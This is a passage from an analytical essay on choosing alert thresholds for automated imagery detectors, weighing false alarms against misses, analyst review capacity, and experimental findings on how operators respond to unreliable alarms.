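If the two errors cost the same, β is 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6, so c is 2.3 and the threshold is 3.3. Only 9.7 percent of launcher images and 0.05 percent of the others score that high. The same steps give the results for two other cost ratios.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag if the probability exceeds | β | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
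|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.9 | 44 | 158 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.99 | 84 | 1,583 | 5% |

At the threshold in the last row, an analyst would open about 20 flags to find one launcher, but this threshold has the lowest expected cost if a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms. The 16 missed launchers and 1,583 false alarms together cost as much as about 3,160 false alarms. At the threshold in the top row, the 90 missed launchers alone would cost as much as 9,000 false alarms.

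The share of correct flags is well above the probability threshold in every row, because the threshold applies to the weakest image that the system flags and most flagged images are stronger. A PPV of 5 percent means an average of 19 false alarms for each launcher found. The designers accepted 100 false alarms per launcher for images at the threshold, and far fewer for launchers that were easy to detect.

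Giving false alarms and misses equal weight is a substantive choice, though it can sound neutral to someone with no view about how bad each error is. When targets are rare, it leads to a system that flags only 15 of 10,000 images and misses nine launchers in ten. If checking a flag takes a minute, equal weight means that finding a missile launcher is worth one minute of an analyst's time, which few people would accept if asked directly.

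A β of 99 is also much stricter than the thresholds people normally use. Swets and colleagues report that thresholds in diagnosis range from a β of about 1/5 (lenient) to about 5 (strict).

The effect is smaller with a better detector. At equal weights, a detector with a d′ of 2.9 would find about 45 of the launchers with 12 false alarms, and one with a d′ of 4 would find about 80 with 8. The choice of weights matters most when the evidence is poor, because many launchers then have scores that other objects could also have.

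### The weights behind common metrics

Developers often choose a threshold by maximising a standard metric, without specifying any costs. Ish and colleagues call this choice an implicit statement of risk preference, because every metric that ranks detectors by a single number involves a trade-off between the two errors. We can work out the trade-off for each metric by finding the threshold that maximises it, then calculating the cost ratio at which the same threshold minimises expected cost.

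Maximising accuracy, or percentage correct, gives false alarms and misses equal weight. The default setting in much software does the same. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the default threshold is a probability of 0.5, and the documentation warns that this is probably not the best choice for a given task. Accuracy is nevertheless very common in research. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the metrics in them. Accuracy had a share of more than half at two of the conferences. At the third, a health conference, the area under the ROC curve was more common.

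Ish and colleagues show how accuracy can favour the less useful of two systems. In their invented example, 10 of 10,000 images are useful. The first system has a hit rate of 62 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, and the second has rates of 10 percent and 1 percent. The second is more accurate, at 99 percent against 98. It raises about 100 fewer false alarms but finds about 5 fewer useful images, so it is better only if missing a useful image costs less than about 19 false alarms.

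Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of empty images on which the system raises no alarm. With 100 launcher images and 9,900 empty ones, a miss therefore weighs 99 times as much as a false alarm. This is close to the 100 in the example only by coincidence. If launchers were ten times rarer, the weight would rise to 999, although each launcher would be no more dangerous.

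Some developers instead make the two error rates equal. With bell curves of equal width, this puts the threshold at the midpoint, where the detector misses 16 percent of the launchers and flags 16 percent of the empty images. Here β is 1, so the implied weight is again 99. These rates produce 16 misses and about 1,570 false alarms. Making the numbers equal would require a much stricter threshold, which would produce 68 of each and imply that a miss is as bad as about 5 false alarms.

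The F1 score is popular for rare targets because it ignores correct silences. Its formula is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. The example detector's maximum F1 is about 0.32, so its threshold would be 0.16, which is right if a miss is about 5 times as bad as a false alarm.

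That weight depends on the detector and the batch of images, not on the harm that a launcher does. If engineers raised the detector's d′ from 2 to 4, the best F1 would be about 0.85 and the threshold about 0.43, as if a miss cost only 1.3 false alarms. For a detector that can't distinguish launchers from anything else, Lipton and colleagues show that flagging every image maximises F1. At a base rate of 1 percent, that corresponds to a miss costing 100 false alarms. The other images in a batch can also change the decision. An image with a 10 percent chance of showing a launcher is flagged if that is the highest chance in its batch, but not if it arrives with many images that each have a 50 percent chance.

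Swets and colleagues mention another common goal, getting as many hits as possible without exceeding a fixed false alarm rate, such as 10 percent. In the example, a 10 percent limit implies a weight of 56, and it would imply about 570 if launchers were ten times rarer.

| How the developer sets the threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Launchers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
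| Highest accuracy | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Highest F1 | 5.2 | 32 | 67 |
| Equal numbers of misses and false alarms | 5.3 | 32 | 68 |
| False alarm rate of 10 percent | 56 | 76 | 990 |
| Highest balanced accuracy, or equal error rates | 99 | 84 | 1,571 |

All five rows describe the same detector and images. An agency that buys software tuned to one of these metrics can do this calculation and ask whoever is responsible for the task whether the implied cost of a miss is roughly right.

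### What happens if the estimates are wrong

Nobody knows the cost ratio exactly, so the next table shows how a wrong guess affects the total cost of errors in the batch. It applies each of the three thresholds to cases in which the true cost of a miss is 1, 10 or 100 false alarms. Totals are measured in false alarms and rounded.

| Threshold set for a miss costing | True cost 1 | True cost 10 | True cost 100 |
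|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 95 | 910 | 9,030 |
| 10 false alarms | 210 | 720 | 5,740 |
| 100 false alarms | 1,600 | 1,740 | 3,160 |
| System switched off | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Misjudging the cost of a miss by a factor of ten raises the total cost a lot. If a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms but the agency sets the threshold as though it cost as much as 100, the total cost is 1,740, which is higher than with the system switched off. The equal-weight threshold never does much better or much worse than having no system.

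Smaller mistakes in estimating the cost of a miss add little to the total cost. If a miss is as costly as 100 false alarms and the agency uses an estimate of 50 or 200, the total cost is only about 9 percent above the minimum. An agency that can narrow the figure to between 50 and 200 can therefore use 100 without refining it further. The number of flags changes far more, from about 960 with an estimate of 50 to about 2,650 with an estimate of 200, which is a large difference for the people who have to open them.

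A wrong base rate raises expected cost in the same way as a wrong cost ratio, because the two enter β as a product. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm and the agency has set the threshold for a base rate of 1 percent. The table compares the results of keeping that threshold at other base rates with the results of recalculating it.

| Actual base rate | PPV at the old threshold | Launchers found after recalculating | False alarms after recalculating | PPV after recalculating |
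|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4 of 10 | 157 | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 84 of 100 | 1,583 | 5% |
| 10% | 37% | 986 of 1,000 | 5,227 | 16% |

If the old threshold is kept, the PPV rises from 0.5 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent to 37 percent at a base rate of 10 percent. At the lower base rate, the system produces about 1,600 false alarms to find 8 launchers. The total cost is about 1,750, compared with 720 at the recalculated threshold and 1,000 with the system switched off. At the higher base rate, the old threshold is much too strict. The system misses 157 launchers, and the total cost of about 17,200 is almost twice the cost of flagging every image.

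Where launchers are rarest, the recalculated threshold finds fewer than half of them, even though each is as dangerous as anywhere else. Finding the remaining 6 would mean reviewing thousands of images of empty ground, and at the stated cost ratio those false alarms would cost more than missing the 6 launchers. Where launchers are common, recalculating the threshold lowers the PPV from 37 to 16 percent, because more of the doubtful images show launchers and flagging them too reduces the expected cost.

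A tenfold error in the base rate is easy to make. If the true rate is 1 percent, a developer who takes the rate from a training set in which half the images show launchers will overestimate the odds of a launcher 99-fold. Checking a random sample of real images gives a better estimate, but if the true rate is 0.1 percent, a sample of 1,000 will contain one launcher on average and may well contain none. Base rates also differ between places, so a single threshold for a whole country will be too strict around the missile bases and too lenient everywhere else.

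### The premises of the rule

The algebra is sound, but it describes a simple world. It depends on five premises.

1. Someone can state the costs. The rule needs only their ratio, but even that requires comparing lives with working hours, which is why Ish and colleagues doubt that cost models suit intelligence work. The costs must also add up, so that ten misses are ten times as bad as one. That fails if launchers travel in groups and finding one leads analysts to the rest. If some launchers matter more than others, the system can use a different threshold for each image, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes. It could, for example, be more lenient within missile range of a city.

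2. Someone examines every flag. At a minute each, the 1,667 flags in the example take almost 28 hours. If the analysts have only three hours, they will never open most of the flags, and a launcher behind an unopened flag is as good as missed.

3. People behave the same at every threshold. The calculation gives a launcher flag the same value whether it arrives among 5 false alarms or 1,583. An analyst who has just opened 50 empty images may look less carefully at the next one.

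4. The aid's verdict is final. If a person makes the decision, that person can reject a false alarm or notice a launcher that the aid passed over, so an error by the aid may cost much less than the same error by the team. The rule also leaves no room for a third answer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* criticises traditional methods for forcing a yes or no on every case, with no option to abstain when the evidence is too uncertain.

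5. Conditions stay stable. The base rate, the costs and the appearance of launchers and empty ground must be the same in use as they were when someone calculated the threshold. All of them can change with the season or the course of a war, and an adversary who learns what the software tends to miss will try to make more launchers look like that.

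## When analysts' time limits how many flags can be checked

The cost-minimising rule assumes that someone opens every flag, which imagery agencies cannot do. Whitworth, the NGA's director in 2024, spoke of "millions of detects" a day, which must mean at least two million. Checking that many at a minute each would take about 33,000 hours, or the eight-hour shifts of more than 4,000 people. There can even be too many detections for the computers. According to Breaking Defense (2024), Whitworth said that their number was "way up" and that processing was already slowing down.

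When analysts can open only some of the flags, the best threshold depends on how many they can open. Ish and colleagues modeled this mathematically for information prioritization, where software chooses what an analyst sees first.

### How the model works

The model calculates how many useful items the analyst will find. Its inputs are the number of items that arrive in a day, the share that are useful, the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, and the number of items the analyst can open.

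This simplified model assumes that each item is either useful or not, and that more items arrive than the analyst can open. The software flags some of them. The analyst opens the flagged items first, in random order, and then the others, also in random order, if time is left. Every item takes the same time to check, and the analyst always recognises a useful one on opening it.

Let N be the number of items that arrive, U the number that are useful, F the number of flags, H the number of useful items among the flags, and M the number of items the analyst opens. While flags remain, each opened item has a chance of H/F of being useful, which is the PPV. So if M is no larger than F,

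useful items found = M × H / F.

After the last flag, the analyst is searching the unflagged items at random, with a much lower chance of success each time. If M is larger than F,

useful items found = H + (M − F) × (U − H) / (N − F).

The graph of items found against items opened is therefore a steep straight line up to the last flag and a nearly flat one after it.

Ish and colleagues apply the model to their two invented systems, and the more accurate one finds fewer useful images. An analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to open 100. Without software, the analyst would find one useful image every ten days.

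| | Accuracy | Images flagged | Useful images found by opening 100 | Images opened to match an analyst without software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | n/a | n/a | 0.1 | 100 |
| First system (hit rate 62%, false alarm rate 2%) | 98% | 206 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Second system (hit rate 10%, false alarm rate 1%) | 99% | 101 | 1 | 10 |

The less accurate system finds three times as many useful images in the same time. An agency content with one useful image every ten days could keep that result and have the analyst open about ten images every three days. It could also divide the gain, for example by having the analyst open 50 images a day and find 1.5 useful ones.

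### Why the model puts no price on a miss

An agency can count the analyst time that a false alarm uses. To estimate the harm from leaving a report unread, it would have to know how the report would have changed the analyst's assessment and what officials would then have done differently. Ish and colleagues think nobody can defend such an estimate.

They therefore leave the two errors in different units. The model treats analyst time as a budget and shows how many useful items remain unfound for each amount of time spent. A manager can use it in either direction, to see what risk a given number of hours leaves or how many hours a tolerable risk would require. To illustrate this, Ish and colleagues trained a text classifier on pairs of questions from the website Quora and treated 15 percent of the pairs as useful. Reviewing 20 percent of the items found about 90 percent of the useful ones,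 and finding nearly all of them took twice as much reviewing. (Launchers at a base rate of 1 percent would be a different problem, so these figures say little about imagery.)

If analysts will spend three hours reviewing flags whatever the threshold, the best threshold is the one that finds the most launchers, whether a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms or 10,000. Choosing the threshold therefore doesn't require knowing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but deciding whether three hours is enough does.

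### Flag as many items as analysts can open

Under most conditions, the software should flag exactly as many items as the analysts can open. For example, the detector with a d′ of 2 searches 10,000 images, 100 of which show a launcher. The analysts have three hours, enough to open 180 images at a minute each.

| Threshold | Images flagged | Launchers among the flags | Launchers found in three hours |
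|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (misses and false alarms cost the same) | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Matched to the analysts' time | 180 | 42 | 42 |
| Lenient (a miss costs 100 false alarms) | 1,667 | 84 | 9 |

With the lenient threshold, the flags include 84 launchers, but the analysts have time to open only about one flag in nine, so they find about the same share of those launchers. With the strict threshold, they finish the flags in a quarter of an hour and then search almost 10,000 unflagged images at random, finding one or two more launchers. The lenient threshold has the lowest expected cost if analysts open every flag, but it does worst of the three when their time is this limited.

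The result holds if each further image the software flags is less likely to show a launcher than those already flagged. This condition can fail if the detector gives its highest scores to some harmless object, such as a type of crane. Ish and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because engineers can fix such a detector by combining several thresholds.

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, reach the same rule in a different way. They prove that, when the number of flags is limited, the detector that finds the most targets flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios until it reaches the limit. If a detector flags more items than people can handle, Fraiman and Fraiman reduce its hit rate in proportion, because they assume people act on a random subset of the flags.

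The lenient threshold does damage because analysts open the flagged images in random order. If they could see the scores and opened the highest first, they would find the same 42 launchers whether the software flagged 180 images or 1,667. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach for teams that watch company networks for intruders, where one detection tool with six active rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week. A threshold set by hand usually produces too many alerts or too few, so they rank the alerts and have analysts work down the list until time runs out. Their ranking combined five simple signs of risk, such as how many different rules had fired on the same machine. Its area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) averaged 0.92 over eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for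 ranking by the severity level attached to each rule.

A ranked list works when a whole batch of images arrives before analysts start work. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that their model suits warning systems less well, because warnings arrive one at a time. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of payment fraud, compares two ways of choosing alerts as payments come in. One flags a fixed share of each hour's payments, and the other flags payments whose probability of fraud exceeds a cutoff. Both become stricter when alerts pile up. With half the usual number of analysts, the hourly share led to a loss share of 0.399, compared with 0.314 for the probability cutoff. A fixed share sends analysts weak alerts in quiet hours and leaves out strong ones in busy hours. The hourly share did better only when the scores had become so distorted that the probabilities were useless. For warnings, an agency should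 therefore match flags to capacity over a longer period rather than hour by hour.

### The better system can change with capacity

Suppose an agency is choosing between two systems for the same 10,000 images. System A flags 80 images, of which 40 show a launcher, and System B flags 400, of which 80 do. If analysts can open 80 images, they find 40 launchers with A and 16 with B. If they can open 400, they find 42 with A, including 2 in images it didn't flag, and 80 with B. The two systems yield the same number of launchers when analysts can open about 200 images, so a change in how many they can open could make the agency's choice wrong even if neither system changes.

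Under the formulas of Ish and colleagues, such a reversal occurs only if one system has the higher PPV and the other the higher NPV. Their claim that reversals generally occur whenever neither system is better on both error rates is therefore too strong. Their own example is an exception, because the first system finds more of the useful images at every capacity short of opening every image, even though the second has the lower false alarm rate.

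The comparison is also unfair if the agency can adjust the thresholds, since A might beat B once it flags 400 images too. But a reversal can remain after the adjustment if the two ROC curves cross. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a hospital warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With each model at its best threshold, a model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.806 served up to 22.8 percent more patients who needed care than one with an area of 0.826. The area averages over all thresholds, including many that a hospital with few staff would never use.

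### Unequal items and imperfect reviewers

The model treats all useful items as equally valuable, though Ish and colleagues concede that one report may be critical and another merely informative. Ranking items by expected value instead of probability accounts for this difference. An image with a 10 percent chance of showing a launcher worth 100 points has an expected value of 10, so analysts should check it before an image with a 50 percent chance of showing a radar worth 5 points, which has an expected value of 2.5. *A new perspective on classification* (2022) takes this general approach, and notes that earlier work on fraud, direct marketing and customer loss acknowledged limited capacity without building it into the method. If some items take longer to check than others, analysts can divide each item's expected value by the minutes needed to check it. Someone still has to judge how much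 worse it is to miss one target than another, but not how many working hours either is worth.

The assumption that reviewers never make mistakes is more serious. If they recognised 80 percent of the launchers in the flags they checked, whatever the threshold, every result would fall by a fifth and the matched threshold would still be best. But their reliability may depend on how fast they work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns people who must approve AI output, gives the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. When the volume exceeds this limit, people can still get through it by spending less time on each item, but their reviews become more lenient and less reliable.

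The limit of 180 images in three hours depends partly on how long analysts choose to spend on each one. At 30 seconds each, they could open 360 images, and with the threshold set to flag that many, those images would contain 55 launchers instead of 42. Analysts would find more launchers this way only if the share they recognised stayed above about 76 percent of the share they recognise at the slower pace. An agency could test that with images whose contents it already knows.

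*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also assumes perfect reviewers and calculates the best performance for each review budget, but it gives reviewers different items. The software accepts the clearest detections and rejects the weakest without a human check, and people review those in between. To get the most items right, they should start with those closest to a 50 percent probability. That could suit a long-term count of forces, where a few wrong detections do little damage, but it would be reckless for strike targets, where people also need to check the software's most confident detections.

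Analysts may also not open flagged images first, as the model assumes they do. Chan and colleagues give the example of 100 people who each have a 10 percent chance of requesting a service, or 60 percent if software flags them. The service has room for ten and chooses among the requests at random. Because the 100 people would make about ten requests without any flags, a rule that only matched expected requests to places would flag nobody. The best policy is to flag the 30 people with the highest scores, because 18 of the expected 25 requests then come from them. An agency has a similar problem if its analysts skip some flags and browse unflagged images, so matching the number of flags to capacity would no longer be exactly right.

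Some users also demand a minimum PPV. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of South Korean critical care doctors in which the median answer was that at least 28.5 percent of a warning system's alarms should be correct. At the matched threshold in the launcher example, only 23 percent of flags are correct. Raising this to 28.5 percent would mean flagging about 126 images, so the analysts would find 36 launchers instead of 42 and have almost an hour left over. Finding six fewer launchers makes sense only if a lower PPV would lead the analysts to ignore flags or check them carelessly.

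### When to hire more reviewers

Setting the threshold to fit the staff's time can leave an unacceptable risk. In the launcher example, the best possible use of three hours still misses 58 of the 100 launchers. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* gives real figures for a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die within 30 days. When staff could review 10 percent of patients, the model identified 52 percent of the deaths. To identify 90 percent, it had to flag 37 percent of patients. On data from other hospitals, flagging 10 percent of patients identified only 34 percent of the deaths, and identifying 90 percent would have required flagging three in four patients.

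Ish and colleagues would answer that their model shows managers this risk so that they can decide whether to pay for more review. That is a fair reply, but a manager who makes that decision is also judging how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if no one writes it down. Fraiman and Fraiman prove that a threshold set by capacity is the same as the ordinary best threshold for some other base rate. Because the base rate and the cost ratio are multiplied together in β, it is also the best threshold for some cost of a miss. With three hours of review, it is the best threshold if a miss costs about as much as 9 false alarms.

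The next table shows how results for the same detector and images change as review time increases, with the threshold in each row set to match the time available.

| Review time per day | Images opened | Launchers found | Images to open for one more launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 180 | 42 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 360 | 55 | 18 |
| 12 hours | 720 | 69 | 37 |
| 24 hours | 1,440 | 82 | 83 |
| 28 hours | 1,667 | 84 | 101 |

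An agency that stops at three hours of review a day misses launchers that analysts could find in about ten minutes each. If it believes that a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, it should add reviewers until they work a combined 28 hours a day, where the capacity threshold equals the cost-minimising threshold. This would reduce the total cost of errors from the equivalent of about 5,900 false alarms to about 3,200. Beyond 28 hours, more reviewing would cost more than it gained, so any spare analysts should do other work.

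The extra hours may cost more than the existing ones, because the agency has to recruit and train people or take them from other work. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) studies a similar choice in hospitals. A shortage of intensive care beds reduces the benefit of a model that selects patients for them. Converting surgical beds recovers part of the benefit, but each false alarm then does more harm because it takes a bed from surgery. If a new analyst's minute costs twice as much as an existing one's, avoiding a miss is worth only 50 of the new analyst's minutes. The agency should then stop at about 16 hours, when reviewers find three quarters of the launchers.

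None of this requires knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If officials can agree only that a miss is somewhere between 50 and 200 times as bad, even the lowest figure justifies 16 hours of review, more than five times the current three. Ish and colleagues' doubts about quantifying the harm of a miss are a good reason not to trust a single figure, but a rough lower limit may be enough to show that a team is too small.

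Better software is an alternative to hiring. A detector with a d′ of 2.9 would find about 73 launchers in three hours, more than the weaker detector finds in twelve. An agency that neither hires nor improves its software will find a smaller share of launchers as collection grows. If the number of images tripled at the same base rate, as it might if Bredenkamp's forecast for the NGA's data is right, its analysts would find only a quarter of the launchers in three hours, and finding the next one would take about four minutes.

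## How false alarms and misses change what operators do

Setting the threshold to minimise cost or to match analysts' time relies on the assumption that an analyst handles a flag the same way whether it arrives with 5 false alarms or 1,583. Psychologists have tested this assumption, mostly on students in simulated cockpits and control stations, and found that it often fails. People who get many false alarms tend to respond to alerts more slowly, and sometimes not at all. When an automated aid misses many targets, its users tend to go back to looking for targets themselves, which can harm their other work.

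### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer proposed in 2001 that people depend on an automated aid in two separate ways. Compliance is the tendency to act on the aid's alarms, and reliance is the tendency to assume that nothing is there when the aid is silent. Suppose software sounds a tone when it detects a launcher in drone video. An operator who turns to the video as soon as the tone sounds is complying, and one who writes reports instead of watching the video while the software is silent is relying on it.

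Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) that compliance should depend on the PPV, the share of flags that are correct, and reliance on the NPV, the share of silences that are correct. Neither should depend on the other's measure. When a tone sounds, the operator needs to know how often tones are right, and launchers the system missed on other days have no bearing on that. Similarly, past false tones are no reason to distrust a silence.

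If people followed this rule, a more lenient threshold would lower their compliance and raise their reliance. In the batch of 10,000 images with 100 launchers, moving the detector with a d′ of 2.9 from its strict threshold to its lenient one lowers the PPV from 42 to 5 percent. It also lowers the chance that an unflagged image shows a launcher from about 1 in 360 to about 1 in 4,000. An analyst who knew this would examine each flag more sceptically and worry less about the unflagged images.

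Low compliance can be reasonable. If 95 percent of flags are wrong, an analyst should check each one before reporting it, and the harm comes from checking too late or not at all. Researchers measure compliance in different ways, such as how soon people look at the evidence after an alert, how soon they respond, or how often they agree with the alert. False alarms can affect one of these measures much more than another.

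### Drone pilots with an unreliable alarm

An alarm is most useful to someone with other work to do, because it saves them from constantly watching the raw data. Both kinds of error reduce that benefit. After many false alarms, people finish what they are doing before they respond, or they double-check the evidence first. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. After many misses, people keep looking at the raw data themselves instead of waiting for the alarm, which leaves less attention for their other work.

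In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens looked for both effects in people flying a simulated drone. Participants steered it between waypoints, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An alarm sounded whenever the software detected a failure. Dixon and Wickens later wrote that more misses reduced only reliance, as Meyer's theory predicts, while more false alarms reduced compliance and seemed to reduce reliance too. The experiments measured the other tasks too imprecisely to establish whether false alarms reduced reliance.

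In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to see where 39 student pilots looked during a similar mission. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told the pilots which error to expect.

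| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of viewing time on the ground picture | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Ground targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
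| Delay before responding while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges within about four seconds of an alert, as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. But in quiet periods they spent more than three times as much of their viewing time on the gauges as the perfect-alarm group, and more than pilots with no alarm. They spent less time on the ground picture and found the fewest targets there.

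The false-alarm-prone alarm hurt performance most when pilots were busy inspecting something on the ground. Pilots with this alarm took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then examined them for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group before responding. They detected fewer than half as many failures as pilots with no alarm, even though at least two thirds of their alerts were genuine. When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure.

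Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm, which doesn't fit the theory. Their alarm missed only one failure, so they could have trusted it almost completely when it was silent. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots generally suspicious of the system.

With only ten failures per pilot, these figures are rough. Differences in ground targets as large as these would arise about one time in ten even if the alarms had no effect, and the pilots with no alarm found more targets than those with a perfect one, probably by chance. The delays for the group without an alarm also imply, implausibly, that pilots responded to a failure, on average, several seconds before they looked at the gauges. The comparison between the two faulty alarms is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that group.

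*Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) tested an unreliable aid that searched for military targets, a task much harder than reading gauges and closer to intelligence work. Participants searched at the same time as the aid, and the study varied how much priority they should give this search over another task. An aid that was right only 60 percent of the time still improved their performance, perhaps because the search was so hard without help. But when the aid was prone to false alarms, directing participants' attention to it worsened the combined performance of person and aid. A supervisor who responds to ignored alarms by ordering staff to pay them more attention could therefore worsen performance.

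### Thirty-two false alarms or thirty-two misses

The drone pilots each met only a few errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave people many more, along with a second task that they could measure continuously. Their 32 participants, all undergraduates, used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target at the top of a screen while watching a gauge at the bottom. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to combine a needle and a bar into one number, such as 5,975, and press a key if it was outside a stated range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

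Participants completed 20 practice trials and then 80 test trials of 30 seconds each. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the test trials. One group had no aid, while the others heard a synthetic voice announce failures with varying accuracy.

| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
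| Miss-prone | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

The two faulty aids made opposite kinds of error, and each was right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent. Participants knew which kind of error their aid made, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their own answer was correct. Someone following the theory would ignore the gauge until the false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert, then check the gauge carefully. With the miss-prone aid, they would press the key as soon as they heard an alert and otherwise keep watching the gauge.

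The false-alarm-prone aid did more harm to the gauge task. Dixon and colleagues measured how well participants' final answers separated failures from normal readings.

| | No aid | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alert | n/a | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

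Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than both those with the miss-prone aid and those with no aid. The miss-prone group's sensitivity (d′) was also lower than the unaided group's, but that difference was small enough to be chance. When the miss-prone aid gave an alert, people responded as fast as they did to the perfect aid, so misses had not reduced their compliance.

The slow responses fit the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which villagers ignore a real wolf, but the wrong answers fit it less well. Participants accepted 93 percent of the correct alerts and also 35 percent of the false ones. These rates imply that the average participant with the false-alarm-prone aid overlooked about 3 of the 40 failures and reported about 12 that hadn't happened. With the miss-prone aid, the figures were about 2 and 7. Most of the extra mistakes therefore came from believing false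 alarms. An imagery team with the same problem would send false detections up the chain of command and be slow to report real ones.

Dixon and colleagues used the joystick task to test reliance, counting tracking error only in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also excluded one participant from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking, which lowered that group's average error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false alarms harm other work more than misses do.

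Tracking was worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the perfect one, although neither aid ever missed a failure. The 2006 report gives average errors of 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid. These two figures are probably swapped, because a lower error means better tracking and the report also describes tracking as apparently better with the perfect aid than without one. The false-alarm-prone group had a much higher average error than either figure.

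### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest reasons why people might watch a gauge themselves even though their aid never fails to monitor it. Frequent alerts may distract them. The false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 alerts, compared with 40 from the perfect aid and 8 from the miss-prone one. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may persuade people that the aid is bad at everything. Experiments can test this second explanation by making the two errors equally visible. When Wiczorek and colleagues did so, a low PPV still reduced reliance.

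*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* gives some support to the idea of general distrust. In that experiment, a higher false alarm rate lowered trust, which reduced compliance and, in a group facing high risk, also affected reliance. Trust did not appear to explain how misses affected reliance. People may watch more closely after misses because they have worked out that they need to, however much they trust the aid.

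The third possibility is that participants were preparing for the next alert. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on nine trials in ten, between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and was wrong almost half the time. Someone expecting this might read the gauge in advance to judge the alert quickly. Dixon and colleagues point out that these participants judged alerts slowly, but they might have been slower still without preparing. If this is the explanation, the poor tracking reflects the work of checking alerts and is little evidence of whether participants trusted the aid when it was silent. The effect would also matter less in a search where the software flags only a few images in a hundred, since an analyst can't usefully prepare for a flag that probably won't come.

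### Results that point the other way

Lowering an aid's alert threshold reduces misses, so the operator can leave the raw data alone while the aid is silent, but it also produces more alerts, which interrupt the operator's other work. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), found that the benefit of fewer misses can outweigh the interruptions. Student pilots kept a cursor inside a rectangle while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. In one experiment the simple on-off alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft, and in a second it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots in the second experiment complied less with the alerts, but they did better at the cursor task and judged conflicts more accurately.

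In the second alert system, 72 percent of alerts were correct, which is only slightly below the 78 percent in the first experiment and much better than the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment. Delay also did less harm, because it becomes clearer whether two aircraft will pass too close as they approach, so a pilot who waits a few seconds has better evidence. Waiting rarely gives someone looking at a still image better evidence. The comparison is between two experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed. Colcombe reported the opposite in a dissertation on similar alerts, where higher false alarm rates led to worse tracking and worse memory for other information.

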